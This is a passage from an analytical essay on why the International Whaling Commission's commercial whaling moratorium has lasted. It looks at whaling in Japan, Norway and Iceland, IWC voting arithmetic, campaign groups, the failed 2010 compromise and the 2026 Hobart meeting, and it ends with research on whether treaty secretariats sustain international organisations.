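Japanese whalers had less freedom because Japan withdrew its objection in 1985 under pressure from the United States and ended commercial whaling at the end of 1987. In *After Withdrawal from the IWC*, Fynn Holm, who has done fieldwork in Japan's whaling towns since 2015, describes three branches of the industry: a factory fleet in the Antarctic, large boats that hunted big whales near the coast, and small boats that hunted smaller ones.

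The large coastal branch closed in 1987, which Holm attributes to overhunting and poor demand. The Japanese government compensated the fishing companies that ran it. These companies had other business to fall back on, and the payments gave them less reason to keep fighting the ban.

Japan's Antarctic fleet survived because in 1987 the government used the treaty's science exemption to turn it into a research operation. The Institute of Cetacean Research, a new semi-private body with ties to the government's Fisheries Agency, planned the expeditions. A new company, Kyodo Senpaku, carried them out with 200 employees, a factory ship and three catcher boats. After the scientists had collected their data, the company sold the meat in Japan. IWC rules allowed this, although critics called the programme commercial whaling under another name.

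Japan's whaling industry lost money under the moratorium. *Sink or Swim* calculates that sales fell short of costs by about $223 million between 1988 and 2009, and counts $164 million in subsidies over the same period. In 2008/09, research whaling needed nearly $12 million to break even. The institute and the ministry set the price of the meat, often too high for the market. In 2007/08 they planned sales of $64.6 million but achieved $48.8 million. Wholesale prices nearly halved between 1994 and 2006, and stocks of whale meat in Japan's main cold stores grew from about 1,500 tonnes in 1997 to about 4,000 tonnes by 2005.

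An unregulated company with those accounts would probably have scrapped its ships. Research whaling kept the crews in practice and the factory ship in use. By the logic of Coate and Morris's model, that also gave the company more reason to seek the ban's repeal.

Research whaling also gave officials a reason to care about whaling. The expeditions' stated aim was to collect data that would persuade the IWC to lift the moratorium, so the institute's work supplied the government with arguments for whaling. The institute's staff depended on research whaling for their jobs, and Japan needed research whaling only because it could not hunt commercially. An organisation in that position might campaign sincerely against a ban and still be fairly comfortable under it.

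The interests of the institute and the small coastal whalers did not always match. In 2011 a tsunami destroyed the whaling station and ships at Ayukawa, a town of 1,400 people on Japan's north-east coast. The local company hoped for public money to rebuild. Journalists then discovered that 2.28 billion yen of reconstruction funds set aside for whaling would go towards protecting the Antarctic fleet from protesters. One member of parliament suggested that the money was really meant to pay the institute's debts. The Ayukawa company rebuilt its station with its own money.

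### The whaling towns

The moratorium hit small coastal whalers more directly than anyone else in Japan. Before the ban they caught about 300 minke whales a year, their most valued catch because customers wanted the fresh meat. Nobody considered these minkes endangered. After 1987 the whalers had to rely on smaller species that the IWC does not regulate. Japan repeatedly asked the IWC for an emergency minke quota, supported by a group of social scientists who had documented hardship in the towns, but the other members refused each time.

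In Abashiri, on Japan's northern coast, most whalers quit whaling in 1988. Some retired, others took up fishing or dolphin hunting, and one later became a successful whale-watching guide. Two whaling companies kept their permits but had no ships or crews, so they relied on whalers from other towns to catch one or two whales a year for each company.

Research contracts kept the other companies in business. In 2002, after the IWC had refused the emergency quota, the institute expanded its North Pacific programme and hired the small coastal companies to catch another 100 minkes a year. This work came to provide about 40% of the Ayukawa company's income. It also gave crews more days at sea and put fresh minke meat back on sale in the towns.

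The contracts made the companies less independent. In 2014 the International Court of Justice ruled that Japan's Antarctic hunt did not fully meet the treaty's conditions for scientific whaling. The institute then also revised its North Pacific programme, which the ruling did not cover. From 2017 the new plan cut the coastal catch to 80 minkes, added ports and lengthened the research season, which interfered with the companies' own hunts. The head of Gaibo Hogei, a company with two ships and a crew of about 20, told Holm that research whaling had only ever been a temporary way to keep the small companies in business.

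When Japan announced in December 2018 that it would leave the IWC, the whalers got what they had been requesting for 30 years. Holm visited three of the towns soon afterwards and found little celebration. Of the 40 or so remaining coastal whalers (including those who worked on shore), many were past retirement age. Their equipment was old and they had no capital to replace it. A former whaler in Abashiri could not see how the town would resume whaling without boats, equipment or young people who wanted the job. Gaibo Hogei was not hiring, because its head did not expect the government to allow a larger catch.

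Residents of Ayukawa had hoped for 30 years that the ban would end, but now they worried that its end would help other ports. The town's station could handle only whales up to eight metres long, and crews had struggled to find enough minkes nearby since 2013. If commercial whaling grew, residents expected it to move to ports closer to the big cities.

These interviews are good evidence of what people in the towns expected, but weaker evidence of what the moratorium caused. Ayukawa's population had already fallen from 3,700 in the 1950s to 2,200 by 1988, a decline Holm links to overhunting and weak demand. Rural towns across Japan were also losing people and industry. In Abashiri, though, the timing is hard to explain without the ban, since most whalers stopped in the year they lost the right to hunt minkes.

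### Japan since 2019

Japan gave up Antarctic whaling when it left the IWC. Holm had suggested that Kyodo Senpaku, having lost its research contracts, might bring its factory ship home and hunt large whales in Japanese waters, and the company did roughly that. It has since replaced the ship, which had served for more than 30 years, with the Kangei Maru. The Japanese broadcaster KBC's report *世界唯一の捕鯨母船「関鯨丸」博多港初入港* (2026) calls the Kangei Maru the world's only whaling factory ship. It is about 112 metres long, and it took 70 whales, including Bryde's and fin whales, on the voyage before its August 2026 visit to the port of Hakata.

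A new factory ship is expensive, so investing in one suggests that the company expects the Japanese government to keep supporting whaling for a long time. Research whaling had kept this company at full working size. The small coastal companies, with their part-time contracts, were in a much worse position to expand.

Kyodo Senpaku still has to find people who want whale meat. Its ship, the Kangei Maru, can store 450 tons of it, according to Fukuoka Now's *Whaling Mother Ship Makes Hakata Port Debut* (2026), and the company said the ship visited Hakata to encourage local people to eat more whale. Visitors could collect free whale croquettes and rice bowls.

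Current figures for sales and subsidies are harder to find, and some come from hostile sources. *高谈海洋“生态”的日本，为何跟鲸鱼过不去？* (宦, 2026), a commentary in the Chinese Communist Party's newspaper People's Daily, reports that coastal whale meat sold at auction for 1,000 to 3,000 yen a kilogram in 2023 and that the trade handles over 1,000 tons a year. It also accuses the Japanese government of propping up whaling with subsidies, but gives no amounts, and says the research institute and Kyodo Senpaku share offices and staff. Its claim that whaling involves about 100,000 jobs is very hard to reconcile with a company of 200 people and some 40 coastal whalers, so its other numbers deserve caution too.

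Leaving the IWC freed Japan's whalers from the ban, but it did not bring back the industry of the early 1980s. As in Norway, whalers still faced a commercial barrier. The Antarctic hunt has ended, and the main company is giving away food to build a market.

### Iceland's last company

Iceland has one active whaling company left, Hvalur, which hunts fin whales with two catcher boats and about 150 seasonal workers (Gronholt-Pedersen, *Iceland's Last Whaling Company Shrugs Off Threat Of Permanent Ban*, 2026). Weak demand and poor profits helped keep the boats in port in 2024 and 2025, according to AFP's *Iceland resumes whale hunt amid protest* (2026).

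The boats went out again in June 2026. They caught 93 fin whales in a 94-day season and spent about 25 of those days in harbour because of bad weather, according to Iceland Review's *Iceland’s Whaling Season Ends After 93 Fin Whales* (2026). The licence allowed 150 whales, but 34 of those had to come from waters off eastern Iceland. *Hvalveiðum sumarsins er lokið* (2026), in the regional newspaper Skessuhorn, explains that these waters are too far from the company's station for the boats to tow whales back, which left a usable quota of 116.

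The season therefore went better than it first appears. If the boats had caught whales at the same rate on the 25 lost days, they would have taken about 127, more than the usable quota. The 2026 shortfall probably came from the weather. The two idle years are much better evidence that Icelandic whaling struggles to find customers.

Hvalur still returned after those two years, presumably because its owners had kept the ships and could hire enough people. Smaller or less patient companies may not manage this. The hunt now depends on a single firm, so its owners could end it.

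The Icelandic parliament could end it too. In September 2026 the government said it would introduce a bill the following February that could ban whaling permanently. Hvalur's chief executive, Kristján Loftsson, told Reuters that parliament had discussed such bills before and "every time it ended in nothing". A similar proposal in October 2023 did not become law. In a poll reported in June 2026, 41% of Icelanders opposed whaling, a third supported it and 26% were neutral.

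Whaling is legal in Iceland, so Hvalur's opponents are the ones who have to win a vote. Hvalur may have a lot of political strength for a company with two boats, but its survival so far doesn't establish that. Freitas-Groff's referendum research suggests that existing policies tend to last even without strong defenders, which helps the moratorium at the IWC and the whalers in Iceland. The 2027 bill would be a tougher test of the company's influence.

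### How much of the decline did the moratorium cause?

Norway's records allow a rough estimate of the moratorium's effect. Norwegian whalers caught 4,741 small whales in 1958 and 418 in 2026, a fall of 4,323. The catch had already dropped to 1,963 by the year of the IWC vote, so 64% of the decline came before the moratorium, which could have caused at most the other 36%.

The actual share is probably lower. Norway caught around 2,000 whales a year before the ban and sold just over half of the products to Japan, so losing that market could account for a fall of about 1,000 whales in the annual catch. This is about two-thirds of the decline since 1982, but only 23% of the decline since 1958. The rest of the fall since 1982, roughly 500 whales, would come from weaker sales at home and from owners finding better uses for their boats.

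The estimate could be wrong in either direction. It assumes that Japan would have kept buying, but falling prices and growing meat stocks there suggest that Norway would have lost some of those sales anyway. But the five-year stop may have done lasting damage at home, if shoppers got used to other meat and crews settled into other work. International disapproval could also have put off younger buyers. Catch figures can't show whether these effects occurred.

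Fleet size offers a second way to estimate the moratorium's effect, but the result depends on what we assume would have happened without it. If the decline between 1958 and 1982 had continued, Norway would have had about 40 whaling boats in 2001 and 17 in 2024. It actually had 33 and 11, which would mean the moratorium made only a small difference. But if the fleet had stayed at its level of 1974 to 1983, there would be about 80 boats today, and the moratorium could have removed most of them. The first assumption is more convincing for recent years, because boats kept leaving while quotas rose. The second fits the mid-1980s better, when the catch collapsed and the price went up.

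The moratorium seems to have sped up a decline that weak demand would have caused anyway, and to have removed an export market that might have supported a larger fleet for some time. Its effect was probably greater in Japan, where it ended the legal minke hunt that small coastal companies depended on. Their catch never returned to its old level. But even in Japan, overhunting and poor demand had weakened the large coastal branch before it closed, and subsidies kept the Antarctic branch larger than sales alone would have.

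Norway, Japan and Iceland, where whaling survived, also had unusually committed supporters of it. Looking only at these countries could understate the moratorium's effect, so a full account would also have to cover how many of the countries that stopped whaling might have continued without it.

The decline weakened these whalers politically less than the theory would predict. Japan left the IWC partly for its few remaining coastal whalers, Norway's government paid for lobbying as its fleet shrank, and Iceland's last whaling company has survived several attempts to ban it. In all three countries, whaling kept more political support than its size would suggest, and in Norway and Japan the state bore much of the cost. That support secured the whalers' right to hunt in their own countries' waters, but not the three-quarters majority needed to end the moratorium.

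## Who came to defend the whaling moratorium?

When the moratorium passed in 1982, it already had enough defenders to prevent its repeal. Repeal takes three-quarters of the members voting. Twenty-five governments had voted for the ban and seven against, so its supporters had 16 more votes than they needed to block a reversal. Later growth in support therefore can't explain why the ban survived its early years. It might explain why supporters rejected a compromise in 2010 and why a proposal that needed only a simple majority failed in 2026.

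### What the voting rule explains

A change to the catch limits needs three-quarters of the votes cast, not counting abstentions, so supporters need at least three votes for every vote against. If all 89 IWC members vote for or against, a change needs 67 votes, and any 23 members can block it.

In practice, some members stay away, and some that attend can't vote. *Summary of the 69th Meeting of the International Whaling Commission* (Penniman, Harris and Pinto-Bazurco, 2024) reports that 57 governments had voting rights that year. If all 57 had voted, 15 could have blocked a change.

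The table lists four votes in which members divided over commercial whaling. For each one, it shows how many votes the ban's supporters would have needed to block repeal if every member had taken the same side on repeal as it did in that vote.

| Vote | For the ban | Against | Needed to block repeal | Votes to spare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1982, adopting the ban | 25 | 7 | 9 | 16 |
| 2006, declaration calling it "no longer necessary" | 32 | 33 | 17 | 15 |
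| 2018, Japan's plan to bring back commercial whaling | 41 | 27 | 18 | 23 |
| 2024, the EU's resolution on commercial whaling | 37 | 12 | 13 | 24 |

(The Environmental Investigation Agency names 13 governments that voted against the 2024 resolution, one more than the announced count. The last two columns come out the same either way.)

These were votes on different questions, so the comparison is rough. But even in 2006, when the ban's supporters lost, they had nearly twice the votes they needed to prevent repeal. To overcome 32 opponents, the pro-whaling side would have needed 96 votes, more than the IWC's membership today.

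The table also shows little sign that support grew steadily. The ban's side won 78% of the votes cast in 1982, 49% in 2006, 60% in 2018 and 76% in 2024. It received four fewer votes in 2024 than in 2018. Its share still rose because the other side's votes fell by more than half, partly because Japan had left.

Of the ban's 25 original supporters, Antigua and Barbuda and St Lucia have since joined its opponents. The remaining 23 are exactly enough to block repeal if all 89 members vote. Some of them may also have left or changed their minds, so the ban probably needed new supporters as the membership grew, but only a few. On this arithmetic, the voting rule explains nearly all of the ban's formal survival.

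The same rule has protected whalers from further restrictions. Brazil first proposed a whale sanctuary in the South Atlantic in 1998, and it has never passed. In 2018 the vote was 39 to 25 in favor with three abstentions, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, well short of the required 75%. In 2024 it was 40 to 14, again with three abstentions, or 74.1%. The sanctuary would have passed if one opponent had abstained, but not if one abstaining government had voted for it, because 41 votes out of 55 is still less than 75%.

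The sanctuary failed again at Hobart in 2026, this time by four votes, according to taz's *„Bittere Bilanz“ für Meeressäuger* (2026), which notes that two supporters, Finland and Luxembourg, were absent. Their votes would not have been enough. Each extra vote also raises the total, so closing a gap of four would have taken between 13 and 16 more supporters. (Attendance at Hobart is uncertain. Alberts reports that all 89 member governments came, but The Queenslander's *‘Not all good news’ amid whale conservation anniversary* (2026) puts the number at about 63, which fits better with the absences.)

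In 2022, opponents of the sanctuary who were too few to block it in a vote prevented the vote by leaving the room, according to Mark Simmonds, director of science at OceanCare. The chair announced that too few members were present to continue, and someone later spotted most of the missing delegates in the lobby of a nearby hotel. The animal protection group HSI named Antigua and Barbuda, Cambodia, Iceland, Kiribati, Laos, Morocco and St Lucia among those that stayed away. In 2024 the acting chair settled the quorum at the start of each session, so a later walk-out could not stop a vote.

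### Governments that hardened their position

Many of the governments that now defend the ban on principle once described it as temporary. In *The Truth about the Commercial Whaling Moratorium*, Morishita (2013) reviewed the records of the debates. In 1974 the American commissioner asked for a ten-year halt because the data on whale stocks were poor. Sweden said in 1979 that it would discuss reopening whaling once the science improved. In 1981 the United Kingdom accepted that other countries had a legitimate commercial interest in whaling and said that "what we had in mind is a moratorium and not a permanent ban".

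Japan got a different answer in 2014, when it asked the IWC for a quota of 17 minke whales for its coastal whalers, a number too small to be profitable. In *The Dawn of the New Whaling*, Moronuki, a negotiator from Japan's Fisheries Agency, says that one government objected because Japan had not finished the full procedure for calculating the quota. When Japan asked whether that government would agree once the procedure was complete, it said it opposed any whaling. In 2024 the United Kingdom urged every country to end its whaling programme.

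This looks like policy feedback, since the governments' commitment to the ban seems to have grown while it was in force. But some may have wanted a permanent ban from the start and asked for a temporary one because it was easier to win. Morishita, who works at a Japanese fisheries research institute, allows for this when he writes that members discussed the ban as ordinary resource management "at least on the surface". Public opinion could also have turned against whaling even without the moratorium.

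Governments probably found it easier to take a harder line against whaling as their own whaling industries declined. Australia closed its last whaling station in 1978, so by 1982 it had no whalers left to compensate or placate. Most countries that once hunted whales no longer do, so their ministers can oppose whaling abroad at almost no political risk at home.

St Lucia has been more consistent than its votes suggest. When it supported the moratorium in 1982, its delegate told the meeting that the proposal was about catch limits, not a total ban. A government that believed this could reasonably sponsor a plan to reconsider the limits 40 years later.

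The European Union's members supply a large part of a blocking minority, and they make the ban more stable by acting together. At the 2024 IWC meeting, Hungary opposed lifting the moratorium on behalf of all the EU states in the IWC. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision on the position to be adopted* (July 2026) would set a joint position for the next three meetings. Where the EU has such a position, a member state that wanted to change its stance would first have to persuade the others.

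### What campaign groups gained

Some of the best-known campaign groups are older than the ban, including WWF, founded in 1961, and Greenpeace, founded in 1971. Others that are now prominent at IWC meetings came later, including the Environmental Investigation Agency, founded in 1984, and the Whale and Dolphin Conservation Society, founded in 1987 and now called Whale and Dolphin Conservation. These dates are only weak evidence that the ban created its own defenders, because environmental groups of all kinds multiplied in those years, and although the ban may have given these groups a cause, they could have found another.

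The groups' access to meetings is better evidence of what they gained. In 2011 IWC members agreed on a trial procedure for campaign groups to take part in the main sessions. In 2016 the groups won the right to attend and speak at some of the meetings held between those sessions. At the 2024 meeting, OceanCare spoke for 17 groups against lifting the moratorium, and Whale and Dolphin Conservation spoke for 18 against a resolution on whales and food security. The Animal Welfare Institute, one of the older groups, announced a £30,000 gift to the IWC.

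These gains came roughly three decades after the ban and gave its defenders a louder voice, but both sides could use them. The IWMC World Conservation Trust and the Global Guardian Trust used their time at the same meeting to support the proposal to lift the moratorium.

New groups have also appeared in countries whose governments vote with the whalers. In 2024 the Benin Environment and Education Society, backed by 20 other organisations, told the IWC that West and Central African societies had no tradition of hunting whales for food. *Whose Whales?* (Gilkes, 2026) reports that 11 local groups in Antigua and Barbuda formed Antigua Protect Whales to ask their prime minister to drop the 2026 proposal. These campaigns are among the best candidates for defenders that could not have existed without the ban, because without it their governments would have had nothing to try to repeal. But they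 began only once the ban was threatened, as Baldwin and Robert-Nicoud's argument would predict.

### Has the campaign become an end in itself?

Groups that depend on a cause may defend its symbols after those symbols stop being useful. Morishita calls the moratorium a "sacred cause, symbol, stereotype, and fortress" for the anti-whaling movement and argues that campaigners use it to sustain a false belief that all whales are endangered. He opposes the moratorium, so his view of their motives deserves some suspicion, but conservation scientists and campaigners have made related complaints.

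In 2004 the IWC's Scientific Committee commissioned outside experts to review the Southern Ocean Sanctuary, which its members had created around Antarctica in 1994. The reviewers shared the aim of protecting whales but concluded that the sanctuary was "not ecologically justified". Its goals were vague, nobody was monitoring whether it met them, and it did nothing about pollution or climate change. They thought it gave people "a false sense of security".

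A later external review, which the Scientific Committee presented in 2024, found that the sanctuary was meeting its objective and encouraging research on whales and their ecosystems. This suggests that the sanctuary had improved, or at least that it did more than the first reviewers thought. The two reviews don't necessarily contradict each other, because the first asked for measurable goals and a management plan, and the IWC had 20 years to supply them before the second.

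The moratorium doesn't cover dolphins and small whales, and campaigners themselves complain that the fight over large whales leaves these smaller species exposed. At Hobart, Switzerland proposed a resolution against hunting them but withdrew it on the third day. Kämmerer (2026), in *Blog zur IWC-Tagung 2026*, written for the German group Pro Wildlife, called the animals sacrificial pawns. Other groups could answer that defending the moratorium had not used up all their influence, since members passed resolutions at the same meeting on ship collisions and on a fish trade that kills dolphins in nets.

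This evidence doesn't show whether campaigners defend the ban out of conviction or to protect their salaries, because a group that sincerely thinks whaling is wrong would make most of the same choices as one that wants to keep its donors. The two motives would lead to different choices if a deal offered fewer dead whales in return for giving up some of the ban's symbolic force. A deal roughly like this was offered in 2010.

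### Whale watching

Campaigners often point to whale watching as the business that replaced whaling. OceanCare's *Antigua and Barbuda submits whaling resolution* puts its value far above anything whaling could earn, which is easy to believe given how little Norway's catch now earns. HSI claims that most former whaling nations have successfully moved into whale watching, but a country can gain that trade without its whalers finding work in it. In Abashiri, for example, the whaler who became a guide was an exception.

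A profitable industry can also leave political advocacy to others. At the 2024 meeting, governments and campaign groups made the case for whale tourism. The Dominican Republic argued that the South Atlantic sanctuary would help tourism, and New Zealand pointed to the IWC's whale-watching handbook. Penniman and colleagues' accounts of the debates on the sanctuary and the moratorium name several conservation groups and several pro-whaling groups that spoke, but no tour company.

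The companies may have little at stake. Whaling threatens a whale-watching operator's income only if it takes whales from the same population, frightens them away from the tour boats or puts visitors off the country. An operator in the Caribbean who shows tourists humpbacks loses nothing when a Norwegian crew kills a minke in the North Atlantic. Norway similarly called the sanctuary redundant because nobody planned to hunt commercially in the South Atlantic. Even operators who would benefit may free ride on other people's lobbying.

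Damage to a country's reputation could matter to many more businesses. Gilkes, who has promoted marine conservation in Antigua for decades, argues that visitors come for healthy seas and sailing and may think less of a country that supports whaling. In a poll for a local conservation trust, 62% of residents thought their government's position could harm the country's reputation. Such harm would give hotels and marinas a motive to oppose whaling even if they didn't offer whale watching. So far, this concern has not been enough to change the government's policy.

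Whale watching seems to have given the ban's defenders a good argument but relatively few active allies. It lets a government say that it supports using whales without killing them, which is useful in a treaty body whose founding text commits it to developing the whaling industry.

### Recruiting votes

A government can change the balance of votes at the IWC by persuading other countries to join. The anti-whaling side benefited from this first, when new members helped the ban get the votes it needed to pass in 1982.

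Countries that joined the commission later tended to favour whaling. At the 2005 meeting in Ulsan, South Korea, Japan proposed secret ballots and lost 30 to 27. The Irish Times' *Pro-whaling nations suffer early vote defeat* reported that Gambia, Nauru and Togo, new members that seemed to favour whaling, did not vote because they had not paid their dues or had not yet arrived. If all three had backed Japan, the vote would have been a tie. A year later the pro-whaling side had a one-vote majority, which Scoop's *Japan seize majority at whaling commission* described as its first in a quarter of a century.

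The anti-whaling side's recruitment effort had a much better chance of success. It needed a three-quarters majority only once, to pass the moratorium. After that, each government it recruited offset three votes for repeal. The pro-whaling side could hope to win resolutions and procedural votes, and to block new restrictions such as the sanctuary, but it was never close to repealing the ban.

Japan's critics say it bought its allies with aid. According to OceanCare, when Antigua and Barbuda's commissioner, Daven Joseph, was asked in 2024 about a possible exchange of aid for support, he pointed to more than $200 million in Japanese assistance over two decades and replied, "Is that wrong?" His country has no whaling fleet to protect, and the aid averages more than $10 million a year, or roughly $100 per resident, which is a lot of money for its government.

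Joseph's answer shows that the relationship matters to his government, but not that Japan gave aid in exchange for each vote. Japan may give more to countries that already share its views on fishing, or a small island state may support a friendly donor without being asked. To separate these explanations, it would help to know whether aid rose when a country joined the IWC or changed its vote, and whether similar countries outside the IWC received less.

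Antigua kept supporting whaling after Japan left the commission in 2019, bringing proposals to the next three regular meetings, in 2022, 2024 and 2026. This suggests that it was doing more than a favour for a fellow member, and it may have come to believe in the cause. But Japan still attends as an observer and still gives aid, so Antigua may also have good reason to keep a donor happy.

The industry's remaining support at the IWC comes mostly from governments like this one. Of the 14 that voted against the sanctuary in 2024, only Norway hunts whales commercially. These governments' votes are less dependable than those of rich countries. In 2024 several delegates from developing countries had trouble getting visas, and one of them, the IWC's chair, Amadou Telivel Diallo of Guinea, never reached the meeting. Antigua complained of a "lack of balance" in the room. Nine governments gained their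 voting rights only after the meeting had begun. Some of the fall in the pro-whaling vote since 2018 may therefore be due to who could attend or vote, and could reverse.

### The compromise of 2010

In 2010, after three years of talks, the IWC's chair and vice-chair proposed a deal. The IWC would accept and manage Norway's and Japan's existing whaling for ten years, and the two countries would catch substantially fewer whales. The moratorium clause would stay in the rules throughout. Morishita describes this as a trade in which the whalers would have won on principle while their opponents got a reduction in the number of whales killed.

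Campaign groups pressed anti-whaling governments to refuse the deal, arguing that it would in effect lift the moratorium. Australian newspapers also reacted strongly, and one warned in a headline that the ban might end after secret talks. Members met in Agadir, Morocco, that June and failed to agree.

Japanese officials have explained the failure in different ways. Morishita blames a mistaken belief that the moratorium was permanent, which made any agreement look like a surrender. At the time, though, Japan said a main obstacle was the demand that it end whaling in the Antarctic. Both explanations could be true, since governments under pressure from campaigners may have needed an end to Antarctic whaling before they could defend the deal at home.

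This is the strongest case for the influence of campaign groups, because some anti-whaling governments had been ready to bargain. Moronuki writes that the United States and others sought a compromise because they feared the IWC would collapse. The voting rule can't explain why these governments abandoned a deal that many of them had helped prepare. Domestic pressure is a more likely reason, although Australia's government had its own objections and took Japan to the International Court of Justice that same year.

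By refusing the interim deal, the campaigners gave up an immediate cut in catches. But the deal would have run until about 2020, and Japan ended its Antarctic hunt in 2019 without one. The campaigners could fairly say that the ban outlasted the whaling they most wanted to stop. Their critics could reply that whalers killed more animals in the meantime, and that Japan now hunts outside the IWC's control. It is hard to judge who was right without knowing whether Japan would have returned to larger catches after the ten-year deal ended.

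The pro-whaling governments took the failure as evidence that their opponents would never accept any terms. According to Moronuki, anti-whaling members kept changing their conditions. They first asked for a monitoring system, then for rules on how quickly whales die, DNA checks on meat in shops, and payment by whaling countries for all international inspection. In 2018 Japan proposed a new committee on sustainable whaling, whose unanimous recommendations the IWC could adopt by simple majority. Members voted the proposal down, and Japan decided to leave the IWC.

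### Hobart, 2026

At Hobart, Antigua proposed a special task force on the IWC's unused method for calculating commercial quotas, a more modest step than repeal. An earlier version of the proposal, the IWC's *Draft Resolution for the Implementation of a Conservation and Management Program* (2022), had included "the lifting of the moratorium" in its title. The new title dropped that phrase and referred to sustainable use. The co-sponsors were Palau, St Kitts and Nevis, St Lucia and Togo, along with an unnamed "group that support the sustainable use of marine living resources".

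This proposal was a resolution, so it needed only a simple majority, and a blocking minority could not have stopped it. It would have left the zero catch limits in place but started work on replacing them. Its sponsors gave up without a vote, which OceanCare's *IWC70* attributes to massive opposition from other members. Alberts reports that Grenada, which had not co-sponsored the text, formally withdrew it on the last day.

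After the 37 to 12 vote in 2024, the sponsors had good reason to expect defeat. That majority was due partly to the commitment of anti-whaling governments and partly to Japan's absence. If Japan and all 32 of its allies from 2006 had come to Hobart and voted together, the proposal for a task force might well have passed.

Supporters of the proposal believe they are asking the IWC to keep a promise. In 2024 Antigua argued that whale stocks were robust, that members had meant the moratorium to be temporary, and that they had never completed the review they promised. Norway's chief delegate, Petter Meier, told the Hobart meeting that since 1982 the IWC had been "an example of how an international organisation shall not run its business". IWMC argues that the ban breaches the right to adequate food of communities for whom whales are an important food.

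Opponents answer that few people want whale meat and that whales face growing threats from other causes. In 2024 the IWC's finance committee estimated that a similar task force would cost £97,000 in the short term, and OceanCare said the governments asking for whaling were unwilling to pay for the much more expensive inspections that whaling would require. Australia said long debates on the subject had already "led nowhere" and asked Antigua to withdraw.

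Most Antiguans seem to have paid little attention to any of this. In the 2026 poll, 64% of residents opposed commercial whaling, but 68% did not know that their government supported it at the IWC.

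## Do treaty secretariats keep bans alive?

The IWC's secretariat has about 20 full-time and part-time staff, according to LatestLaws' undated description of the body, *International Whaling Commission, IWC*. None of them can vote on the moratorium, and they have probably done little to keep it in place. Larger secretariats may do more to keep their organisations going, but that is different from preserving a ban, and some secretariats would gain if a ban ended.

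### What staff can do without a vote

Most secretariats prepare meetings, translate documents, give legal advice and answer the press. Even this work brings some influence, because the people who draft an agenda or background paper affect which options governments consider. Staff can also outlast the delegates they serve. In 2024, IWC delegates gave a standing ovation to Stella Duff, an editorial assistant who had joined before the moratorium and was retiring after 44 years. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin records a tribute to Duff as an "encyclopedia of IWC knowledge".

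Larger secretariats employ inspectors and analysts and train officials from member countries. They may help a ban most by producing data on who is complying. A government may abandon a ban if it suspects its rivals of cheating, and good monitoring can remove that suspicion.

Staff may also look for new work when the old work runs out. The political scientist Robert McCalla called this "infinite goal succession", a phrase quoted in *Death of international organizations* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, 2018). *Institutional design for a post-liberal order* (Debre and Dijkstra, 2020) gives the International Monetary Fund as an example. Before the 2008 financial crisis, many people thought the Fund had outlived its usefulness, but its staff helped find it a new role managing global capital flows and lending to rich countries.

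Staff sometimes fight openly for their organisation. When the United States announced in 2018 that it would stop funding the UN agency for Palestinian refugees, the agency campaigned for other governments to give more, and it kept operating. Staff could campaign like this because they believe in the work or for more personal reasons. Debre and Dijkstra cite the scholar Susan Strange, who argued that international officials will fight for their generous pensions.

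### Why international organisations survive

International organisations end more often than their reputation suggests. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni traced 561 founded between 1815 and 2005 and found that 218 (39%) had ceased to exist by 2015. About half of those 218 lasted less than 20 years. Governments dissolved 58 and let 48 become inactive, while most of the others merged or were replaced by a successor. Only four ended because their founding treaty expired.

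Global organisations survived better than regional ones, and older organisations were less likely to end than young ones. The First World War and its aftermath ended nine of the 12 European organisations in the data but only four of the 25 global ones. The IWC is 80 years old and has members on every inhabited continent, so on these results it should be fairly durable whatever its staff do. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni did not measure staff or budgets, but suggested that a large membership might help partly by bringing in more of both.

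Debre and Dijkstra followed 150 organisations between 1815 and 2014 and compared those with more than 50 permanent staff to those with fewer. Of the 36 that ended without a successor or a merger, only four were in the larger group: the League of Nations, the Rhineland Commission, the Soviet bloc's trade organisation Comecon, and the Intergovernmental Bureau for Informatics.

In their full model for the years after 1945, the coefficient for a large staff is −2.22. This means that, other things being equal, a large organisation's risk of dying in a given year was about 89% lower than a small one's:

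1 − e^(−2.22) ≈ 0.89

The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of about 41% to 98%. But staff size was a much better predictor of death than wars between members, falling national incomes or the flexibility built into the treaty.

The staff themselves may not have caused this difference. Governments give large staffs to organisations they value, and they would probably keep those organisations anyway. Debre and Dijkstra acknowledge this problem and say they do not try to settle it. They also had exact staff numbers for only 100 of the 150 organisations, and most of the gaps were among those that had failed. Where the literature gave no sign of a sizeable staff, they counted the organisation as small. Some organisations may therefore count as small partly because they died and left few records.

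The result could also arise if organisations lose staff before they dissolve. Debre and Dijkstra checked older yearbooks and found that few organisations crossed the 50-person threshold while they existed, so this is probably not the main explanation.

In *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, Gray (2018) studied whether 70 organisations set up to promote free trade among their members were active, as well as whether they existed. Gray counted an organisation as alive in a given year if it met and its members traded at least as much as their size and distance from each other would predict. If it met but trade fell short, Gray called it a zombie. From 1948 to 2013, organisations were alive in about 52% of the yearly observations, zombies in 38% and dead in 10%.

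Gray found that organisations were more active when their staff had real authority and their headquarters were in cities where people wanted to work. Gray measured a city's appeal by the extra pay the US State Department gives employees for hardship postings. For example, the founders of the Caribbean trade bloc CARICOM put its secretariat in Georgetown, Guyana, when the country was relatively prosperous. Guyana later became much poorer and more violent, and the secretariat struggled to fill its senior posts.

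This comes closer than the other two studies to separating the staff's influence from the members' wishes, because CARICOM's founders could not have foreseen Georgetown's decline. Gray also controlled for how similarly members voted at the United Nations, in case governments that disagreed had designed weak organisations on purpose. But the crime and poverty that drive away good staff can also reduce trade directly, and the study uses low trade to classify organisations as zombies. None of the three studies shows how long an organisation would have lasted with the same members and different staff.

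They also measure whether organisations survive, which matters less for a ban than it might seem. If the IWC met only occasionally and decided nothing, its zero catch limits would remain in force. An active secretariat that helped governments reach compromises could threaten the whaling moratorium more than a weak one.

### Four secretariats compared

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the preparatory commission for the nuclear test ban treaty and the International Seabed Authority all have more staff than the International Whaling Commission (IWC).

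| Body | Staff | Yearly budget | Present work |
|---|---|---|---|
| IWC secretariat | 20 | £2 million | Runs meetings, supports whale science and conservation |
| OPCW | 500 | €80 million | Inspects chemical plants, investigates attacks |
| Test-ban commission | 300 | $130 million | Runs a worldwide network that detects nuclear explosions |
| Seabed Authority | 50 | $12 million | Oversees exploration for minerals, drafts mining rules |

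(All figures are approximate. Those for the last three bodies date from around 2023 to 2025.)

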